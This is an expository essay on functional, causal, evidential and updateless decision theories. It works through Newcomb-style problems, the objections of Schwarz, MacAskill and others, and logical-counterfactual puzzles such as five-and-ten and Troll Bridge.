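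By then she is 99% confident that the opaque box is full. This gives her no reason to take the other box too, because to evaluate that option she must set F to "two boxes", and the prediction changes with it. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her act changing while an accurate forecast of it stays the same, though she does not think that a signal travels back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the usual dominance argument for two-boxing to imagining that a sound calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They add that each way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot decide between the theories. For the same reason, the fact that FDT never recommends an option that is dominated in its own sense is no evidence for FDT.

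In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to people with the lesion and −$1 to people without it, and that the agent cannot tell which desires she has. People with different desires have different decision functions, so the lesion determines which function controls her body. Suppose she is in fact running the smoker's function and assigns probability p to having the lesion. Setting the function's output to "smoke" changes neither p nor her chance of cancer. It changes her act only if she has the lesion, so smoking has the higher expected value by p × $1,000.

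Followers of EDT and CDT can turn their models of Newcomb's problem into models of the smoking lesion problem by renaming "two boxes" to "smoke" and "empty" to "dead". A follower of FDT cannot, because her graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from F to the prediction, while her graph for the lesion problem has no arrow from F to the cancer. Because of this difference, she can take one box in Newcomb's problem and still smoke in the lesion problem.

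In XOR blackmail, the node is F(letter), her output on receiving the letter. If she sets it to "pay", the predictor writes only when there are no termites. If she sets it to "refuse", the predictor writes only when there are termites. Let t be the chance of termites before any letter comes, which neither setting affects. Her expected losses are:

- Pay: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000
- Refuse: t × $1,000,000

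Refusing saves (1 − t) × $1,000. CDT also recommends refusing, but the two theories differ on what would have happened if the person had paid. Suppose someone has refused and does have termites. If she follows CDT, she thinks the letter would still have come and she would have been $1,000 poorer, which could happen only if the predictor had made a mistake. A follower of FDT thinks the letter would never have come.

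| | Moves with the output | Stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | Act, prediction, contents of the opaque box | The $1,000, the predictor's error rate |
| Smoking lesion | Act (if she has the lesion) | Lesion, cancer |
| XOR blackmail | Act, prediction, whether the letter comes | Termites |

### Death on Olympus

In *New paper* (2017), which announced a conference paper by Soares and Levinstein (2017), MIRI claimed that FDT outperforms all earlier theories in every case the paper considers. That is too strong, since EDT does as well as FDT in Death in Damascus, and CDT does as well as FDT in XOR blackmail. The *Journal of Philosophy* version, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), has a milder abstract that no longer describes the counterexamples to CDT and EDT as "fatal". Both versions present a new case against CDT, in which the best option is causally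 dominated.

Levinstein and Soares lead up to it with Random Coin, a case of Ahmed's that Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss. Death, a perfect predictor, is again coming for a man in Damascus, who values his life at $1,000 and can travel to Aleppo for free. For $1, he can buy a coin whose toss Death cannot predict, which would raise his chance of survival from zero to one half. Under CDT, at least one of the two cities is worth $500 or more, whatever probability he assigns to Death being in Damascus. The coin is worth only $499, so he should not buy it. Under FDT, Death's location depends on the output of the man's decision procedure, so each city is worth nothing and the coin is worth $499. He should therefore buy it.

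Levinstein and Soares designed Death on Olympus to be a problem that causal decision theorists cannot avoid by revising how CDT handles unstable choices. The man can now also climb Mount Olympus, which costs $1,001. If he dies there, he gets a conversation with the gods that is worth $1,501 to him. Escaping Death is again worth $1,000.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
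| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than either going to Aleppo or staying in Damascus, so every standard version of CDT rules it out. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so he can only receive $0 in Aleppo, $0 in Damascus or $500 for climbing. FDT and EDT therefore both recommend climbing.

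The example shows that the trouble does not come from instability alone. But I doubt it will persuade anyone who already takes two boxes, because Newcomb's problem has the same structure. In both, people who choose the dominated option predictably end up richer, and two-boxers already hold that this does not make the choice rational.

Levinstein and Soares also describe a case in which FDT recommends taking both boxes. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor relies on eye colour alone, a blue-eyed agent who knows this should take both boxes under FDT, because the prediction does not depend on her decision function. They admit that FDT still needs a theory of when two different algorithms are similar enough to be treated as the same, since a predictor may run only a rough approximation of the agent.

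### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. He published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his main example, a blackmail victim can escape ruin by paying $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain she will never face such a choice again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz replies that she *is* being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

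How accurately the blackmailer must predict who would refuse, for FDT to recommend refusing, depends on the amounts of money at stake. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own version, the victim can pay $1,000 or suffer $1,000,000 of damage. If the blackmailer mistakenly targets 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and FDT recommends it. At 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and FDT would recommend paying. If ruin again costs $1,000,000 but the demand is only $1, FDT recommends refusing only if the error rate is below one in a million. The advice that shocks Schwarz therefore applies to a situation that hardly any refuser will ever face. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the few who do face it should refuse, even if they know that the blackmailer has made a mistake about them.

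Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, but he disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people who have received the demand, followers of CDT lose $1 and followers of FDT lose everything. As in XOR blackmail, which theory does better depends on whose losses are averaged.

His Procreation case is harder to answer this way. A man knows having children would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not have been born, so under FDT he should have children. A son who followed CDT would have none and would be happier.

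This looks like a fair problem in which FDT loses. The son's payoff depends on what he does and what his father did, not on how he decides. A defender can say the comparison is unfair, because the son who follows CDT benefits from a father who followed FDT. In families where everyone followed CDT, the son would not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, in which somebody punishes anyone who acts as a copy of a particular FDT agent would. They say the proper comparison for a follower of CDT is a game with a CDT copy, but they admit they have no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into its counterpart for another. Until someone finds one, they can't rule out Procreation as a counterexample without choosing the comparison ad hoc.

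Schwarz thinks an easier way to get agents who resist blackmail is to give them different desires. Someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission will refuse to pay under CDT, and blackmailers will leave her alone. This may be good advice for an engineer, but it doesn't help an agent without that pride work out how best to get what she wants.

### The bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill posed a more extreme case in a LessWrong post, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put a bomb in Left only if it predicted that she would take Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note explaining that it had predicted Right and so planted the bomb. She is the last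 person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her again.

FDT recommends Left because, if the agent's decision function outputs "Left", there is almost certainly no bomb and she saves $100. The expected harm of choosing Left is the badness of burning to death divided by 10²⁴, which is worse than losing $100 only if burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. CDT and EDT both recommend Right.

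MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain of her situation and of how much utility each act would give her should choose the act that gives her the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle.

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied in the comments. He described FDT as an umbrella term for MIRI's decision theories, vague partly by design, and used updateless decision theory to defend the verdict. He argued that, judged by the probabilities that define the problem, someone disposed to take Left does better with odds of a trillion trillion to one. If she then finds a bomb, her complaint is like that of a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. I find the comparison only partly convincing, because a gambler who has lost cannot take back the bet, while the agent in front of the bomb can still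 pay $100 and live. Demski explains why it is good to be disposed to take Left, but MacAskill already allows that a good disposition can produce a wrong act.

Wei Dai noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, her choice does not depend on what she would do if she saw one. A real bomb then means that the predictor has made its rare mistake, and updateless decision theory also recommends Right. If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she might reason that taking Right saves her life if she is real and makes no difference to her if she is simulated. Dai conceded that updateless decision theory cannot recommend Right on these grounds, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person is "me". He saw this as a problem if the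 theory is meant for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values, but not if it is meant for designing an AI, which need not have them.

Defenders of functional decision theory can reply to the Bomb case, but their reply will convince only people who already judge acts by the odds that held before the agent saw the bomb.

### Which processes compute the same function

MacAskill also objects to FDT's reliance on whether two physical processes compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. If the sign has its usual meaning on both, the two machines compute different functions. If the foreign convention is the reverse, they compute the same function and display the answer differently. He sees no further fact about which function the foreign machine is "really" computing. In Newcomb's problem, then, both FDT's advice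 and whether the predictor has run the agent's algorithm depend on how one interprets the predictor's states.

Looser standards create a different problem. On most accounts of physical computation, a process computes a function if its states can be matched with the steps of the computation, and a complicated process can match many functions. Part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. To imagine a different output, she would also have to imagine a different economy, and the economic differences could outweigh the payoffs she was trying to compare.

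Demski agrees that a good account must avoid this result, and that FDT has no such account yet. He thinks we need facts about which computation is running anyway, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. He also suggests that an agent's views about subjunctive dependence could be subjective, as her prior probabilities are. This would give each agent an answer, but two agents with the same evidence and desires could get opposite advice about the same pair of boxes.

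Levinstein and Soares say that Death need not run a copy of the traveller, because if his appointment book is reliable, its entries depend on the traveller's algorithm however Death came by them. But the predictor who goes by eye colour is also reliable, at least about blue-eyed people in general, and they deny that this prediction depends on the agent's algorithm. The difference must be that the appointment book would have had a different entry if the traveller's algorithm had given a different output. MacAskill's objection stands on this point, because that is the relation he wants them to explain.

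### When small differences flip the advice

In one case, a lesion-like process inclines people to take one box and also, by some blind mechanism, fills the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. In another case, an intermediary inspects the process, works out what the agent will do, and fills the box accordingly. Here FDT presumably recommends taking one box. MacAskill describes a series of cases in between, in which the intermediary understands less and less of what she is doing. Somewhere along the series, a trivial physical change must reverse FDT's recommendation, which he finds implausible.

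Demski answers that every theory of expected utility has such tipping points. An agent picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0.999, and a tiny change in their values can reverse the choice. That is true, but at an ordinary tipping point the two options are almost equally good, so it matters little which one the agent picks. If subjunctive dependence is all or nothing and the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing goes from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better in a single step.

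The jump disappears if the agent can be unsure whether the prediction would follow her output. Let d be her credence that it would. The expected advantage of one-boxing over two-boxing is then d × $980,000 − $1,000, which rises smoothly with d and passes zero when d is about 0.001. I think this answers the complaint about sharp jumps well, but it assumes that there is a fact about the dependence for her to be unsure of. It therefore still needs an account of what makes two processes compute the same function.

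### Agents who do not know their own algorithm

Much of the later argument has taken place on LessWrong, where posts about FDT that link to MacAskill's critique were still appearing in July 2026. Kocurek, himself a causal decision theorist, gives an academic reply in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He sets aside the verdicts that Schwarz and MacAskill find absurd and addresses the charge that FDT requires agents to suppose something impossible, since a fixed function could not have had a different output, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have had a different sum.

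Kocurek answers that "my decision algorithm" can work like "the tallest person in the room", a description that would have picked out someone else if other people had been there. Most people do not know which function describes their decision-making. When such a person asks what would happen if her algorithm recommended one box, she can imagine having a different algorithm, which is possible. He argues that FDT still recommends one-boxing, smoking and staying in Damascus on this reading. The difficulty remains for an agent who is certain which function she computes and would keep that belief whatever the output. An artificial agent with access to its own source code might be such an agent.

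On this reading, FDT may lose a result that its creators wanted. If the agent had run a different algorithm, a predictor who studied her would have noticed. It is much less clear that a distant stranger who happens to share her present algorithm would also have acted differently, as the alien calculator example seems to require.

Schwarz has a further technical objection that Kocurek answers only in part. James Joyce proved that anyone whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that his theorem covers FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz doubts this, partly because credences may stop obeying the probability axioms once an agent supposes a mathematical falsehood. Kocurek argues that credences can still obey them. But Joyce's theorem also assumes that when an agent supposes an act, she becomes certain that she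 performs it. Under FDT, a blackmail victim who supposes that her function's output is "refuse" thinks it likely that she never receives a demand, so she is not certain that she refuses one. Kocurek's argument does not address this problem, so FDT still lacks the kind of foundation that Joyce gave CDT.

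## Reasoning about outputs a computation does not give

A follower of FDT compares her options by supposing, for each one, that her decision function outputs it. If she is a deterministic program, the function has only one output, and supposing a different one contradicts mathematics, just as supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159 does. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that this is a problem for any exact definition of the best available action, because the definition has to compare what the program does with things it logically cannot do.

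*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* uses the term "counterpossibles" for counterfactuals that start from a logical impossibility. Logical counterfactuals are counterpossibles about the output of a fixed computation. Ordinary logic gives no guidance about them, because it treats "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false, whatever Q may be. If a program provably outputs "two boxes", one can prove both "if it outputs 'one box', it gets $1,000,000" and "if it outputs 'one box', it gets nothing".

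CDT has a similar problem with physics. In a world with deterministic laws, if someone had acted differently, it seems that either a law would have failed or the universe would have started out differently. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's theory of counterfactuals is meant to avoid both results, though Schwarz is not convinced that it does. FDT's suppositions conflict with arithmetic itself, and the conflict is hardest to avoid for a program that can read its own source code.

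### Five and ten

A program must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. Write A for the note it takes and U for the money it gets. The program knows its own code and the rules of the problem. It decides by looking for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe how programs run. It searches for a proof of any statement of this form:

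If A = 5, then U = x; and if A = 10, then U = y.

If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. We assume for now that it can search through every possible proof.

The program takes the $5, although its design looks sensible. Let S be the statement "if A = 5, then U = 5; and if A = 10, then U = 0".

1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. The program finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
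3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It does not take the $10, so the second half of S is also true, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if PA proves S, then S is true.

These steps only describe what a program does, so PA can prove the conclusion in step 5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, PA then proves S itself. So the program finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

Nothing in this reasoning is false. PA also proves that if A = 10, then U = 10. The two conditionals about the $10 are compatible because the program never takes it. People who work on the problem call the useless conditional a spurious counterfactual.

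### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "PA proves P" and ⊢ for "PA proves" when it stands in front of a formula. Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

In words, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true, yet PA cannot prove this about itself in general. If P is a contradiction, □P → P is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

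The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Gödel showed how to construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way. Assume that PA proves □P → P, and reason inside PA:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is also provable.
2. PA can check the proof of L, so "L is provable" is provable too.
3. From these two, P is provable. By the assumption, P is true.
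4. So if L is provable, then P. This is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L.
5. Since L is provable, P follows.

In the five-and-ten problem, S takes the place of P. If the program found a proof of S, it would act on that proof and so make S true. This is enough for a proof of S to exist.

### Searching from the best outcome down

Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure called proof-based UDT that avoids this problem. Earlier attempts used a graph in which someone had to mark every place where the agent's algorithm occurs, even if another machine runs it in a different programming language. Proof-based UDT needs no such marks, because it uses proofs to determine how the agent's output affects everything else.

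The procedure lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the available policies and asks whether PA proves that following the policy leads to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which there is such a proof. (If there is none for any outcome, it picks the first policy in alphabetical order.)

Soares and Fallenstein apply the procedure to a blackmailer who has read an agent's source code. He can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays him $100 million, but he releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The best outcome for the agent is to lose nothing. There is a proof that refusing to pay leads to this outcome, because the blackmailer predicts the refusal and does not release the virus. There is no such proof for paying, because an agent that pays gets blackmailed, so the procedure selects refusing.

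In the five-and-ten problem, the procedure starts with the outcome of getting $10. Suppose it checks the $5 note first and finds a proof that if A = 5, then U = 10. It would then take the $5 note and get $5. PA could verify this, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists, and the procedure moves on to the $10 note and finds a proof that if A = 10, then U = 10. Similarly, a proof that the agent will not follow a policy cannot lead it to choose that policy, because choosing it would refute the proof.

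Modal UDT expresses the same search in provability logic. This lets us calculate what the agent will do in simple problems without running an endless search.

Proof-based UDT still needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program will ever stop, because otherwise it could never be sure that a proof does not exist. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not write a practical program. The procedure also fails when no policy has a provable outcome, which can happen when chance is involved or when other agents are searching for proofs about what the procedure will do.

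The third limit appears when the procedure evaluates some other program. Suppose the policies High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the program under evaluation always outputs Low. PA proves that the program never outputs Med, so PA also proves that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3. The procedure may then name Med as the program's best policy, although High is better. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether such a program is any more an agent than a rock with "Low" written on it. Still, an outside observer can see that High would have had a higher payoff, and proof-based UDT does not capture that judgement.

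### Probabilities, chicken and exploration

An agent that faces chance events needs expected utilities, which it could try to calculate by conditioning on each possible output. But a deterministic agent that knows its own output gives every other output a probability of zero, so it cannot condition on them. Logical uncertainty avoids this problem at first, because an agent can know its source code without having computed what the code will do. However, the agent may work out its output while still deliberating, and then the problem returns.

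Even probabilities above zero can mislead. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a version of the cosmic ray problem, where the best action looks bad because it is evidence of damage, although the damage is a possible cause of the action, not an effect.

One remedy is to stop the agent from becoming certain of its own choice. Researchers call this "playing chicken" with one's own proofs. Demski's *Troll Bridge* connects four versions of the idea:

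- If you prove that you will not take an action, take it at once.
- If you give an action probability zero, take it.
- If you give an action a probability below some small threshold, take it.
- With some small probability, choose an action at random.

The first rule solves the five-and-ten problem. S and the rules of the problem together imply that the program will not take the $10. If the program found a proof of that, it would immediately take the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove S. Random choice, or forced exploration, also helps agents that learn from experience, because they eventually try every action and see what happens.

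### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* presents a problem in which these remedies fail. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10 if the bridge holds, or wade through a stream, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff, and wades if it can prove nothing useful.

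Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves B, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing has a better payoff than −10.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA can also verify that the agent does cross, so PA is inconsistent.
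5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves B, then B is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves B. The agent also has a proof that wading is worth 0, so it wades.

The agent is certain that the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed, which is strange because crossing cannot make PA inconsistent. Demski does not object to the wading itself, since the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and the agent cannot prove that.

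Demski shows that an agent that weighs probabilities does no better. This agent is certain of whatever it can prove. It crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Otherwise it compares expected utilities, and wades if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of the probability-zero rule. Suppose the agent can prove B. Crossing then has an expected utility of −10, which is worse than wading, so the agent could cross only because of that rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. As before, B is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable.

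The size of the loss does not affect this argument. With a loss of only 0.000001 from an explosion, an agent weighing the risk should cross if it saw more than about a one in ten million chance of crossing safely. This agent still wades, because it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion. Although probabilistic reasoning is not enough in Troll Bridge, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that it avoids another obstacle arising from Löb's theorem, which affects agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion.

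Forced exploration does not help if the troll also counts crossing at random as a dumb reason. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. Demski adds, without giving the proof, that an agent using it may cross safely for a long time and then stop when it discovers the argument. An agent that learns only from rewards is less vulnerable, since it keeps crossing if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good.

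The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved its own consistency and must therefore be inconsistent, so it should not cross. A commenter on the post thought this reasoning was sane. Demski answers with a comparison to chess. If a player assumes that only someone mad would make a certain move, she will expect to play badly after making it, and so she will reject it. But the move may look mad only because she always rejects it. She should work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is mad.

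Demski sees no easy solution, because agents need some form of the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule can make them cross for a dumb reason, which the troll punishes. In a comment on Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, he suggests treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio of probabilities. Under the ratio definition, an agent that is certain of B must expect −10 conditional on crossing, unless it gives crossing probability zero. Without that definition, it could be certain of B but still expect the bridge to hold if it crossed. Demski claims that a procedure like EDT could then handle both five-and-ten and Troll Bridge, but it would need other principles to decide which conditional expectations are reasonable.

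### Supposing a different program

Taylor, who has worked on these problems at MIRI, thinks the search for logical counterfactuals is a mistake. Her example is a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A outputs X. To maintain that it could have taken action Y, the robot seems to need a possible world where A outputs Y, but no such world is coherent. She considers two ways to avoid this problem.

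Counterfactual nonrealism is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. On this view, an agent is uncertain about what it will do, and it considers what follows from each possible action while that uncertainty lasts. A later self, or an observer with a faster computer, may already know the action and so cannot assess the decision in the same way. Taylor acknowledges that the view also leaves the agent open to spurious counterfactuals.

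Taylor prefers policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y after reading that its code was A, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, so it would never have read that its code was A. This removes the contradiction, but what the robot sees now must depend on its whole policy, including what it would do later. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent learns nothing about taking the $10 from a proof that program A takes the $5, because if it took the $10 it would be running a different program. Taylor concludes that the agent does not need the chicken rule. Whether the agent solves Troll Bridge depends on which alternative program it imagines, since a program with an arbitrary exception added might still cross for a dumb reason.

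Demski doubts that such suppositions lead to good decisions. Imagine an agent that has learned from long experience that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine being a program that goes right despite that experience. The most plausible world containing such a program may be very unlike the real one, and going right there might yield 100. The agent would then go right for a reward that the real world does not offer. Taylor replies that it is even stranger to imagine a perfect maximiser choosing the worse option. Demski found her proposal more plausible after this exchange, but still expected it to fail on his example. Her reply compares how strange the two suppositions are, but does not address whether the imagined reward is a guide to the real one.

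Taylor's proposal resembles Kocurek's suggestion that an agent can imagine having a different algorithm. For agents that hold their algorithm fixed, Kocurek considers several existing theories of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones, and others allow mathematical facts as nodes in a causal graph. He favours a third kind, in which supposing something impossible means temporarily reinterpreting the words that express it and asking what else would be true under that interpretation. He admits that there are vastly many interpretations and that context determines which are reasonable. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would still need a reason to choose an interpretation under which the prediction changes with her output.

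Taylor has also modelled the five-and-ten problem in linear logic, which treats premises as resources that an inference uses up. With a single dollar, for example, one can buy coffee or tea but not both. Similarly, the agent can take either note but not both, and it can work out the result of taking each without first proving which it will take. This gives results similar to modal UDT without an infinite search. It also works for an agent that does not know its own source code, but such an agent cannot take account of dependencies that come from the code.

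*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* questions how much this achieves. It argues that spurious counterfactuals arise only because researchers use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals, so another formal system that avoids them should be easy to find. That seems right about five-and-ten, where the correct answer is obvious. But in problems with predictors, people disagree about what would happen if the agent chose differently, and a new notation does not settle that disagreement.

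### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares sees nothing wrong with reasoning about impossible acts. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), he answers an anonymous correspondent who suspects that problems with perfect predictors are inconsistent. He replies that any deterministic program choosing between actions must consider some that it will not take. A programmer writes such a program so that a worse output would contradict its code. Soares thinks the program must consider the right impossibilities, and that CDT picks the wrong ones when it has the man in Damascus imagine escaping Death.

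Soares illustrates this with the cosmic ray problem, in which someone tells an agent that it takes $100 instead of $1 only when a cosmic ray strikes it. A follower of EDT believes this and takes the $1, so the claim stays true. A follower of CDT or FDT takes the $100 anyway, which shows the claim was false. For Soares, making bad situations impossible in this way counts in favour of a decision theory.

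XOR blackmail works similarly. If the predictor is perfect, the agent's policy determines which combinations of letter and termites are consistent. To decide whether to send the letter, the predictor must imagine her receiving it when her house has no termites. If she would refuse to pay, that situation contradicts the prediction. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked", and here the predictor never brings the situation about because she would refuse in it.

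This answers the complaint that FDT is defective simply because it considers impossible outputs, but it does not tell an agent which contradictions to bring about. The program that takes the $5 also makes the outcome where it gets $10 inconsistent. Explaining its mistake requires saying that it would have got $10 by taking the other note, and that requires the missing account of counterfactuals. Soares concedes that researchers have no general method for handling logical dependence, though they can handle it in many simple cases.

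The correspondent also raises an objection that would remain even if FDT's defenders could explain how to reason about outputs a computation does not give. He grants that FDT is best before the agent learns anything, but thinks that once she has learned something, an agent who cares about her own future should do what is best given what she has learned. Soares answers that anyone able to make binding commitments should commit now to act as FDT recommends in every decision problem that begins later, and that followers of CDT should agree. He concedes that no argument would persuade a true follower of CDT to do the same in problems that began in her past.

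## Updateless choice: acting on the prior

According to CDT and EDT, as well as MIRI's correspondent, an agent should do whatever is best given what she has learned. A follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) instead responds to her observation in the way that is best according to her prior, even when the observation shows that this response can only cost her money.

### Seeing the full box

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The small one holds $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the large one only if it expected her to take just that box when she saw it was full. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that anyone who finds the large box empty takes the $1,000. She looks and sees the million. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says she should take both boxes, since that guarantees her an extra $1,000. Taking both is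 also the rational choice under CDT and EDT.

| On seeing the large box full | Large box full | Large box empty | Average by the prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She would take it alone | 99%, $1,000,000 | 1%, $1,000 | $990,010 |
| She would take both | 1%, $1,001,000 | 99%, $1,000 | $11,000 |

An updateful agent who sees that the box is full considers only the first column of payoffs, where taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. A UDT agent compares the averages and leaves the $1,000.

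### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb, the agent who leaves the $1,000 still gets a million. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) devised a case where the agent who follows her prior may only lose money. Demski and colleagues give a version with smaller sums. Omega, the usual name on LessWrong for an honest and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $100 if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. She knows all of this when the coin lands heads and Omega asks her for the money.

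| | Heads | Tails | Average by the prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She would pay | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| She would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, and UDT recommends paying. In Nesov's original, the payment is $100 and the prize is $10,000, so paying is worth $4,950 under the prior.

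Nesov rules out several easy justifications for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so she has no reputation to protect. Even if the universe splits into many branches, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them, so she can't justify paying by pointing to another self who collects the prize. She also learns of the game only after the toss, so she couldn't have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay the $100.

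Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. When Dai wrote the mugging as a short computer program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he left the agent to inspect the prediction routine and judge its accuracy. If Omega predicts correctly with probability R, paying raises the chance of the prize on tails from 1 − R to R. With Demski's amounts, paying is the better policy when (2R − 1) × $100 is more than $10, which means R must exceed 0.55.

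A commenter on Nesov's post gave a more everyday example. A company is selling tickets at $100 each for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of which must win. You are out when the seller calls, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Most people would pay him. But other commenters pointed to two differences. You have a friendship with Bob to maintain, and the example doesn't specify that Bob would have kept the winnings if you were someone who wouldn't repay him. Without that second condition, your willingness to repay doesn't affect what you would have won, so the case isn't a counterfactual mugging.

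### When the offer to commit comes

Both standard theories recommend committing to pay if the agent can do so early enough, but they differ on how early that is. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, works through the timing by supposing that Omega bases its prediction on a detailed scan of the agent.

| Chance to commit comes | CDT | EDT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the scan | Commit to paying | Commit to paying |
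| After the scan, before she learns how the coin landed | Refuse | Commit to paying |
| After she learns that it landed heads | Refuse | Refuse |

Before the scan, committing affects what Omega will find, so it counts as a cause of the prize. After the scan, committing can no longer affect what Omega found, so a follower of CDT sees only an even chance of losing $10. A follower of EDT still treats her commitment as evidence of what Omega found, until she learns that there is no prize. A follower of UDT gains nothing from the offer at any of these times, because she would pay anyway.

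According to the entry, CDT and EDT can also recommend paying if the agent thinks she might be the simulation inside Omega. Only the real agent faces the request if the coin landed heads, and only the simulated one does if it landed tails. If she gives each possibility probability 1/2, paying has an expected value of 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10, which is again $45. As with Neal's calculation for Newcomb's problem, this argument requires that the simulation be conscious and care about the real person's money, and it doesn't apply to an agent who is sure she is real.

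### Gains that come with a loss attached

*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes "all-upside" problems, where the better policy involves no gamble, from "mixed-upside" problems, where it does. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor involves no gamble. Someone who would leave the $1,000 is certain to get the million, while someone who would take both boxes never sees a full box and is certain to get $1,000. The mugging does involve a gamble, because Omega asks for money on heads whether or not the person would pay. If she hands over the $10, she gets nothing back, because the $100 would have gone to a self who, as she now knows, doesn't exist. Whether the gamble was worth taking depends on the probabilities she started with.

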